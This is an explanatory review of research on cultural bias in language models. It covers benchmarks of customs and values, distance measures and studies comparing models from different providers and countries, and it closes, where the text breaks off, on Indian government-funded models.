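# Mitigating cultural bias in language models through training data and fine-tuning

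## What cultural bias means here and how it is measured

Cultural bias in a language model is a systematic gap between the values, norms or knowledge in its output and those of a given population. Language models learn to write and answer questions from very large collections of text, and people now consult them about work, health and family as well as facts.

In one such request, a user writes that their family has found them someone to marry who is educated, financially stable and from a respected family. The user feels no emotional connection, but the relatives say that feelings grow after commitment and have already begun making plans. The user asks what to do. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma and nine others to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often adding a sentence that gave the user's country. On marriage questions,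 models from all three providers gave advice along the lines of "follow your heart". One of the two language models that graded the answers also scored how far each answer put personal autonomy first, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5.

The advice assumes that the choice belongs to the individual, which is what many families are arguing about. It may well still be good advice, and plenty of people in Lagos or Delhi would give it too.

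Switching providers may achieve little when every provider's model answers this way, and people who work on the problem disagree about what to do instead. Some favor models built in the user's own region. Some think naming the country in the prompt is enough, since a model trained on so much text should have learned other ways of looking at a marriage. Others want developers to retrain the model on examples from the culture in question. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, object that most remedies assume the model already has the cultural knowledge and that it only has to be drawn out. They blame the training data, because web text over-represents Western populations and the later stages of training contain little about culture.

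### What the term covers

Researchers use "cultural bias" for several findings that can occur separately. The marriage case concerns values, meaning what a model's answers treat as good, dutiful or permissible. Other studies test knowledge of customs, such as what people eat on birthdays or whether a guest should finish the plate. These questions have a right answer, or something close to one. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between values, what people believe, and practices, what people do. A model could score well on practices and still give every user the same advice about marriage.

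Cultural bias can also be measured by which countries come up when the prompt names none. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, built a set of open questions about culture to find out which regions models favour. One surprising result, as the title suggests, was a preference for Japan. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among options from twelve cultures with no information about the user. They chose British or American options about 35% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from an even spread.

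The term "American bias" needs some care here, because the models' default ratings resemble their picture of the United States more than they resemble Americans' own answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares four models' ratings of 150 everyday scenarios with and without a named society. In three of the models, the default ratings, given with no society named, were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States. In the fourth, the United States came second. The default ratings were not especially close to what Americans themselves had answered. When 90 surveyed societies were ranked by how close their people's answers were to the default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

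A related term, cultural alignment, means how closely a model's answers match those of a given population. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) defines it in terms of the distribution of opinions, since every society contains a variety of stances on any topic and societies differ in the proportions. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, but the subject is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. A high alignment score means only that the match is close, not that a model ought to match a country's majority on subjects such as marriage or religion.

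### Where culture can enter during training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. The model absorbs culture from these documents, and for many models most of them are in English. Jeripity Venkata suspects English-language advice in particular, since self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts are heavily individualist. His guess is plausible, but his experiment did not test it.

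Fine-tuning is all training after pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For cultural bias, it matters who wrote the examples and what they are about. The Aya Dataset, which a large multilingual community wrote by hand, includes a request to explain the Baisakh Purnima festival and the significance of visiting Lumbini. Dolci Instruct, a recent public dataset for this stage, is more typical. About 42% of the items in the sample that Sahu and colleagues examined are mathematics.

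In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models standing in for them compare candidate responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Training then steers the model towards similar answers. Culture can obviously influence these choices through the annotators' tastes. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested an Anthropic model whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. The range of candidates also matters, though this is easier to overlook. If every response tells the user to follow their heart, an annotator in Lagos can't reward different advice.

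Sahu and colleagues estimated how much cultural material each training stage contains by having a language model label samples from public datasets. The model marked any sample that touched on a culture's knowledge, preferences, social dynamics or stereotypes, or on more general items such as food and holidays. It marked 65% of samples from a multilingual pretraining corpus, 12% from Dolci Instruct, 18% from the preference dataset UltraFeedback and under 1% from OpenThoughts, a set of worked problems for training models to reason.

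These percentages are rough. The pretraining sample took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages, a far more even mix than an English-heavy corpus would give. For the later stages, the labels cover only the requests, on the assumption that a request about culture will get an answer about culture. People also don't agree very well on what counts as cultural. On English items, three human annotators reached an agreement of 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the labelling model agreed with their majority at 0.27. A fall from 65% to the teens or below is probably too large for that noise to explain, but a difference like the one between 12% and 18% means little.

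### Tests of customs and everyday knowledge

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday details that people rarely write about online. It has about 52,600 question-and-answer pairs covering 16 countries or regions in 13 languages. A typical question is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", with the country's name replacing "your country". Usually five people who grew up in the place answered each question, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. Models from 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The gap combines two weaknesses, because a model may not know the fact or may handle Amharic badly.

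*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests similar knowledge with 1,696 multiple-choice questions on 45 regions, such as what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Scores depend heavily on the format. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 89.6% when it chose among four options, but 61.4% when it had to judge each option true or false separately and get all four right. The human baseline was 92.4% on both versions. Part of the reason for o1's drop is that multiple choice rewards guessing by association. Always picking the option whose wording is closest to the country's name, without reading the question, scores 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

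*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can apply cultural norms as well as recall them. The model reads some 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judges whether what a character did was acceptable. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. For Egypt the correct answer is no, because leaving a little food there signals abundance and appreciation. The prompt gives the model either the rule itself, the country and an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or only the country. Some stories are labeled "neutral" because they neither follow nor break the norm.

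In 2024 the best models scored below 82% on the benchmark even when the prompt included the relevant rule. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.5% for GPT-5.6 and 92.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in that condition. When the prompt gives only the country's name, their scores fall to 55.9% and 65.3%, but much of this drop is due to the benchmark's design rather than ignorance of local manners. The neutral stories, about 30% of the total, were made by pairing each story with a rule from an unrelated culture. A model given only the country never sees that rule, so it cannot tell that the rule doesn't apply. Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of the neutral stories right in this condition, so its 65.3% overall works out at about 94% on the stories with a yes-or-no answer. GPT-5.6 has more of a real shortfall, averaging about 78% over the acceptable and unacceptable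 stories when forced to choose between yes and no.

### Surveys of values

Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, so researchers compare models' answers with people's survey responses. The most common source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which puts the same questions to national samples in repeated waves. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). That study uses a single item, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. In China, 52% of respondents answered 1, while 39% in the United States answered 10.

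Durmus and colleagues' dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, leans towards public affairs. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey (WVS). In one Pew item, respondents say how far they agree that "men make better business executives than women do". The dataset records the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, so researchers can compare those shares with the probabilities a model assigns to the same options.

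The comparison can show that a model's answers are more lopsided than people's, whichever side the model favors. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%. The share of respondents who chose that answer was 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. Americans were the closest of the three, but the model was still far from matching them because it put nearly all its probability on one answer to a question that divides people.

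### A distance between two sets of answers

To put a number on such gaps, a researcher needs the model's answers as a distribution too. One way is to ask the same question many times (Czolgowski and Iyasele asked it 100 times for each demographic group) and count the replies. The normalised Wasserstein distance then gives the effort of turning one distribution into the other, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers at opposite ends. For a question with K ordered options:

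distance = ( |P(1) − M(1)| + |P(2) − M(2)| + … + |P(K−1) − M(K−1)| ) / (K − 1)

Here P(k) is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and M(k) is the corresponding share for the model. Suppose people and a model answer a five-point question as follows.

| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
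| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 1.2, so answers have to move 1.2 steps along the scale on average. Dividing by 4, the largest possible move, gives 0.30.

Comparing averages would work just as well in this example because the whole distribution has shifted in one direction. People average 3.0 and the model 4.2, again a gap of 1.2 steps. But if the model answered 3 every time, its average would also be 3.0, and comparing averages would show no bias. The running totals would still differ by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance would be 0.20.

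Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to answer the question about God as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education would. Among real men in that group, 37% chose 10, while 90% of the model's answers were 5. The distance between the two sets of answers was 0.365, or about 3.3 steps on the ten-point scale.

The Wasserstein distance also takes the order of the options into account, which some alternatives do not. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement on a five-point scale, a model that always answers "agree" is at a distance of 0.25 from the country's answers, and one that always answers "strongly disagree" is at the maximum distance of 1. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used, is the same for both models. That is a drawback on agreement scales, though it suits questions whose options have no natural order.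 This difference also means that scores from studies using different measures cannot be compared directly.

### The default position on the map

The Inglehart–Welzel map places each society at a point on two axes, based on answers to ten WVS questions. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal autonomy. In one of the ten questions, respondents say whether "greater respect for authority" in the near future would be good, bad or neither. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two axes account for about 71% of the variance between societies. Agarwal and colleagues note that critics object to representing a nation as a single point because this treats it as culturally uniform.

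Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map. They asked each model the ten questions, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (which they must have added in a later revision), and told it to answer as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings of the instruction. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from the African-Islamic group.

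GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map's scale, and was 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia. None of the individual models with published distances was closest to the United States. The models' positions varied much less on self-expression than on religion and tradition, where they showed no trend over time. Naming a country in the prompt brought the three newest models closer to that country's position in 71 to 81% of cases.

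A point on the map is an average, so it cannot show whether a model always gives the same answer. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) again found a single Western-skewed default profile when the prompt named no country. Tao and colleagues had tested only OpenAI's models, so their results did not show whether other companies' models would fall in the same part of the map.

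## Evidence that models from different providers lean the same way

Other researchers have since asked the same questions of models from competing companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers. Most of these models gave answers that favor individual choice and self-expression. The studies differ on how strong this tendency is and which country's answers the models' answers most resemble.

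### Advice on personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata put ten dilemmas, including the marriage dilemma, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In another, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her job six months after the wedding. In a third, an eldest child has a chance to work abroad while their aging parents need support.

Each model answered the American version of each dilemma once, in English. For the other nine countries, it answered three times: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The Nigerian prompts were all in English. With 28 versions of each of the ten dilemmas, the three models gave 840 answers in total.

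Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Venkata averaged the two ratings. He subtracted a benchmark for the country from this average, having derived the benchmark from WVS answers and put it on the same scale. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than people in that country are.

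The average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 had the largest at +0.92, followed by Claude at +0.89 and Gemini at +0.46. The gap varied widely by topic. It was about +1.8 on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage, but −0.26 on whether to challenge a manager's bad decision, where the models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark.

The countries differed even more. The table shows six of the ten countries, with averages calculated from Venkata's published scores. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01.

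| User's country | Advice (1–5) | Survey benchmark (1–5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but by his own scores Russia and China have larger gaps than India. American users also got advice that was more individualist than the American benchmark.

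Japan is the only country where the models' advice was less individualist than the benchmark. Venkata attributes this to the models absorbing an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented. But the advice for Japanese users was about as individualist as the advice for Chinese or Mexican users. Japan's gap is negative because its benchmark is the highest of the ten, so the finding depends on that benchmark being accurate.

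### What the survey benchmark measured

The benchmark has a serious fault, because only one of its five World Values Survey (WVS) questions matches Venkata's description of it. He matched each dilemma with one question, and for both marriage dilemmas he used Q45, which he describes as measuring attitudes to divorce. In the WVS Wave 7 questionnaire, Q45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The published American data carry the same label, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an international catalogue of survey data. Even a question about divorce would have been a rough match, since people can approve of both arranged marriages and divorce.

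| Dilemmas | Venkata's description | Question in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Q45, divorce | Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? |
| Woman's career after marriage | Q75, gender roles | How much confidence do you have in universities? |
| Career against parents' wishes; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Q71, authority | How much confidence do you have in the government? |
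| Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative | Q31, obedience | Do men make better business executives than women? |
| Therapy against the family's wishes; religious event or career | Q6, religion | How important is religion in your life? |

Venkata's figures suggest that he used the wrong data, rather than just writing down the wrong question numbers. On the supposed gender-role question, Germany scores as more traditional than Nigeria, at 2.09 against 2.40. That is hard to believe for gender roles, but quite possible if the scores measure confidence in universities.

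The scaling is doubtful too. Several countries have benchmark values of exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Venkata says these countries' averages lie at the end of the answer scale, which would require every respondent in the country to have given the same answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the range from 1 to 5. Either fault would make the +0.76 unreliable as a distance between the advice and what people believe. The individual country gaps, including Nigeria's and Japan's, deserve even less weight.

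The ratings of the advice don't depend on the benchmark, and they still show a lean. The average rating is above the neutral midpoint of 3 for all ten countries, although for India it is only 3.04. For the other nine it is between 3.65 and 4.23.

These ratings also have weaknesses. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, which is only moderate agreement, and both judges are language models that may share the bias they were rating. Their instructions named the user's country even when the prompt to the tested model did not, so a judge's expectations about Indians could have affected the scores for India. Nobody from the countries concerned checked the ratings.

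A single researcher wrote the dilemmas, and in several of them the user has already taken a side. The newly married woman writes that she does not want to give up her career. In the therapy dilemma, a doctor has recommended treatment for a year of severe anxiety, and the user feels they need help. A considerate adviser in any country might support these users, and the judges would probably rate that support as individualist.

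Venkata found that stating the user's country made all three models' advice more collectivist. With the country stated, switching the prompt from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4. He doesn't call either direction better, since that depends on what users in each culture want. He recommends that developers take country and language into account in fine-tuning and check whether the resulting shifts reflect cultural competence or spurious associations. He also suspects that Gemini's smaller gap comes from its broader multilingual training. That may be right, but the three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

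### Answers to everyday requests

Most requests to a chatbot are more mundane than moral dilemmas about family and duty. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast or an explanation of who the Normans were. They also had people choose between possible answers, so they did not have to guess from the World Values Survey what people would want from a chatbot.

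The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite from four answers to each. One of the four was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, selected the other three so that two represented opposite values and one was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, the opposite values were the two ends of an axis on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

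A choice scored 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on the two axes. The researchers placed 21 language models on the same axes by having them answer the prompts freely and using GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one that people had seen. On answers the researchers had labeled themselves, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the axis.

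People's positions varied widely within every country, but almost all the models' positions in English fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational with self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and found that 41% of people were at or above both. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's.

The five countries' distributions looked much alike, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a simple gap between Western models and non-Western users. On everyday requests, many Americans also prefer more traditional answers than the models give. The researchers suspect the countries looked alike because the prompts weren't political. World Values Survey questions about God or abortion separate countries far more than a request for travel tips does.

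Asking the same model again rarely produces a different outlook. When one model gave four answers, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases and at least one was survival-oriented in 30%. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably produce more variety. This matters for preference tuning because annotators typically choose from a similarly small set of answers.

The pattern was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stayed in the same quadrant but spread out more. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the English version praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version emphasized that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

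The 41% excludes every case in which a person preferred Llama's default answer, so it is not an approval rating. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The omission was sensible because the default usually resembled one of the two opposite answers, giving that side two of the four options, but it also hides how often people liked an ordinary model answer best. When these choices are included, preferences shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in every country still lean towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular-rational values remains balanced.

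It is also unclear how much "secular-rational" means for a request like the one for productivity tips. A list that mentions neither prayer nor family might count as secular only because the balanced answer mentions one of them.

### Questionnaires for American, European and Chinese models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the lean were specific to American companies, the French and Chinese models should not show it. The models answered a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures along six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Many of the questions are about work, such as how important it is to have a boss you can respect.

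Each model took the survey 50 times with no country named. The answers then go into a formula for each dimension. The one for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, is:

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7, the other m terms follow the same pattern, and C is a constant that centers the scores on 50. Luther and Brown compared each model with six countries by adding up the differences across the six dimensions.

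Five of the eight models were closest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 at a distance of 52, GPT-5 at 87, DeepSeek-V3 at 97, GPT-4.1 at 108 and Claude Opus 4 at 114. The DeepSeek models were the furthest from China, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, at 68 and 89, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

The exact distances are less meaningful than they appear. If a model's average answer to one question moves by one step on the five-point scale, its score for that dimension changes by 25 to 40 points, so a single question could account for the whole difference between DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5. Changing a dimension's constant would also shift every model's score on that dimension and could change which country is nearest. The comparison includes only six countries, so a model placed closest to the United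 States might be closer to Australia or Sweden.

The country nearest to GPT-4 depends heavily on the test. It was Iran here and Australia on Tao and colleagues' map. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a third result, by Masoud and colleagues, in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Luther and Brown also repeated the survey with a country named in the instructions. Seven of the eight models then moved closer to the named countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six. The eight models' combined distance fell from 1,276 to 991 for India, but it rose slightly for Iran and from 1,310 to 1,489 for France. Every model told to answer for France ended up closer to the United States than to France.

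A larger comparison tested only this kind of imitation. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had five American and five Chinese models take Hofstede's survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. Whatever the country, the answers stayed near the middle of the scales. This makes a country with middling values, such as India, look well imitated by accident. To correct for that, the researchers calculated a ratio:

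deviation ratio = (distance between the country's real scores and the average of all countries) / (distance between the model's answers and the country's real scores)

A model that ignored the country and always gave the average of all countries would score exactly 1. The United States scored 1.99, well ahead of Germany, which was second at 1.13. China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh was last at 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the models' imitations of those countries were less accurate than the international average would have been.

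The Chinese models also imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people, and better than the American models imitated Americans. Sukiennik and colleagues found that countries whose main language has more content on the web had higher ratios. But the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it could account for most of that correlation by itself.

The best replication on newer models is Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). They repeated Tao and colleagues' map test on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small models from China. Ten landed in the self-expression half of the map, including three versions of Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model, Yi. The other two could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT,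 a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

On the other axis the models split, with six on the secular-rational side and four on the traditional side. Scores ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for one of the Qwen models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the models shared a secular-rational lean as well. The two results may be compatible, because answering an ordinary request without mentioning religion is different from rating the importance of God.

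Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how stable the positions are by wording the instructions in 30 ways, some friendly and some combative. Tone alone moved a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, more than half of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan in Tao and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings.

For each model and question, they then added the variation from rewording to the variation from random sampling and compared the sum with the spread between models. The sum was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 cases, so it would be unwise to rely much on a model's exact coordinates or its nearest country. The lean towards self-expression is more reliable, because on average both the friendly and the combative wordings moved the models further in that direction. However, all the questions were in English, and Zhang and colleagues'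 results in Hindi suggest that the language could matter.

Surveys also miss biases that appear only in a model's explanations. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, examined 280 conversations about the Middle East with GPT-4 and with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them from 0 to 3 on seven patterns that the literary scholar Edward Said had described in Western writing about the region. Both models scored near the maximum for treating Western political concepts as neutral and local ones as cultural peculiarities. Averaged over all seven patterns, Falcon scored worse than GPT-4, at 2.18 against 1.73, but it is a much smaller model. Nobody formally checked Claude's scores against human ratings.

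### Same direction, different size

Models that lean the same way can still differ in how far they lean. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Gemini's gap was about half the size of Claude's and GPT-5.4's. This comparison holds despite the faults in his benchmark, because all three models answered the same prompts and he subtracted the same numbers from each. His figures imply average ratings of about 3.97 for GPT-5.4, 3.94 for Claude and 3.51 for Gemini. Gemini's lean is also roughly half that of the other two when measured from the neutral midpoint of 3 instead of from the survey.

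The models were closer together on personal autonomy, which DeepSeek-V3 scored separately. Gemini averaged 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for Claude and 4.64 for GPT-5.4. Someone who switched from Claude to Gemini would probably get advice that gives more weight to family and community but still puts the user's own choice first.

Chinese models differ from one another too. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares models on Hofstede's dimensions, prompting each in its "native" language. DeepSeek scored low on power distance, close to the American models, whereas Qwen scored close to China on every dimension. The Qwen models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested in English were all on the self-expression side of the map, so Qwen's match with China may depend on the language, the version or the test.

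## Choosing a different model, including one built locally

The simplest remedy is to use another model. This takes no training and no access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release for their main models. Someone who finds Claude's family advice too individualist can try Gemini, whose individualist lean was about half as large in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. Providers who lose users this way have a reason to improve. A government that likes none of the existing models can pay for its own. How far this helps depends on how much models differ, and on whether a model built in a country is closer to the values of the people who live there.

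### How much models differ by origin

Ratings of political figures give the clearest evidence that a model's origin matters. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. The prompts, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden.", gave no hint of the study's purpose. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favorable its own description was, from very negative to very positive.

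The researchers tagged the figures with 61 political positions and averaged the ratings for each tag. Western models gave comparatively high ratings to people associated with minority groups, equality and human rights, while the two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, gave them comparatively low ones. The contrast was sharper when models wrote in the language of their home country. American models writing in English favored Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese mostly favored Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Teuken, a small German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centric models do, stood out as progressive when it wrote in French or Spanish. This is some evidence that developers can deliberately give a model a regional outlook.

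Changing the language of the prompt produced much the same differences as changing the model's origin, so the two effects are hard to separate. For instance, the Arab models' average may depend more on answers in Arabic. Rating heads of state is also a very different task from advising someone on an arranged marriage.

The statements in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* are closer to everyday values. They come from an online debating site, and GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 had to agree or disagree with each one. The American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and that developed countries should reduce the working year, while the Chinese models disagreed with both. The researchers read the answer on internships as a sign of how far a model accepts hierarchy, and the answer on the working year as a sign of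 what Hofstede called indulgence, a society's tolerance of enjoying life. In their main comparison, the American and Chinese models differ on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, in the same directions as Americans and Chinese people do.

However, that comparison includes only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. Agreeing and disagreeing with a statement get opposite scores, so this selection was bound to push the groups apart. The direction of the gap still means something, but its size doesn't. The scores over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2, look quite different:

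| Model | Language | Acceptance of hierarchy | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | English | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 | English | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chinese | −0.04 | −0.70 |

On hierarchy, the American models average −0.31 and the Chinese models −0.24. On indulgence, the averages are −0.16 and −0.30. Both gaps between the countries are much smaller than the gap between the two American models or between the two Chinese ones. Someone looking for a model whose answers favor hierarchy more would learn more from testing individual models than from checking where they were made.

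The results of such a test may carry over quite well to other uses. *GYROval* (2026) reports that models rank in the same order on cultural values when the role, topic or language of the prompt changes, even though their scores can shift by more than 20% of the scale. A buyer could then rank models on one set of questions and expect the ranking to hold in other uses.

The best model on the list may not be much better than the worst. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to four large models in seven languages and compared the answers with those of people interviewed in the same language. With no country named, the average distance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.319 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.341 for GPT-5.4, 0.345 for the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and 0.348 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which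 left about 15% of the questions without a usable answer. The best model's distance was only about 8% smaller than the worst's. Gemini came last here, but its advice leaned least in Venkata's dilemmas, so which provider looks best depends on the test as well as the population.

### What governments are paying for

If the existing models are too similar, the next option is to build a new one. Supporters of local models want more than a better cultural match. In Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*, Fabro Steibel, who runs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, says that someone in Senegal is likely to see a major model's content through the French language and the lens of colonial history. He also argues that a country with its own model can produce technology instead of only consuming it, which would hold even if the model's values were no closer to those of local people.

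India, for example, is funding several models at once. The national program, the IndiaAI Mission, began in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, according to Vision IAS's *India unveiled three Sovereign AI models at the AI Impact Summit* (2026). It supports projects including BharatGen, which started at the engineering institute IIT Bombay in September 2024. BharatGen's first language model, Param 1, was small, with 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers built it from scratch, and a quarter of its training data was in Indian languages. Communications of the ACM puts the usual share in large mainstream models at about 0.01%.

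Its successor, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages and English. BharatGen presented it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and, according to Padmanabhan (2026) in *BharatGen to launch 17-billion-parameter multilingual AI model at India AI Impact Summit*, described it as built from the ground up and trained extensively on Indian data. By early November 2026, BharatGen was moving from building models to putting them into use. It had just appointed an eight-member advisory board, including the head of the National Stock Exchange and two retired military deputy chiefs, and expected its models to be used in government, finance, education, healthcare and cultural preservation. Kanchwala (2026), in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, puts the IndiaAI Mission's contribution at 9.9 billion rupees but notes that another report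 gives a higher figure.

Private companies are also part of the national effort. At the same summit, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and it has announced plans for one with more than a trillion. On November 26, 2026, the government launched another family of models, Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

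Much of the publicity is about language. For example, Sarvam's chief executive said the company's 105-billion-parameter model beats Gemini 2.5 Flash in Indian languages, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). But a model can write excellent Hindi and still give individualistic advice, such as telling every user to follow their heart.

### Six Indian models and six global ones

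Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models made for India match Indians better than other models do. The six Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. They were compared with global models of similar size, including the ones that several of the Indian models were adapted from, and with GPT-4o as an example of a leading model. Two of the four tests concern values and the other two concern practices.

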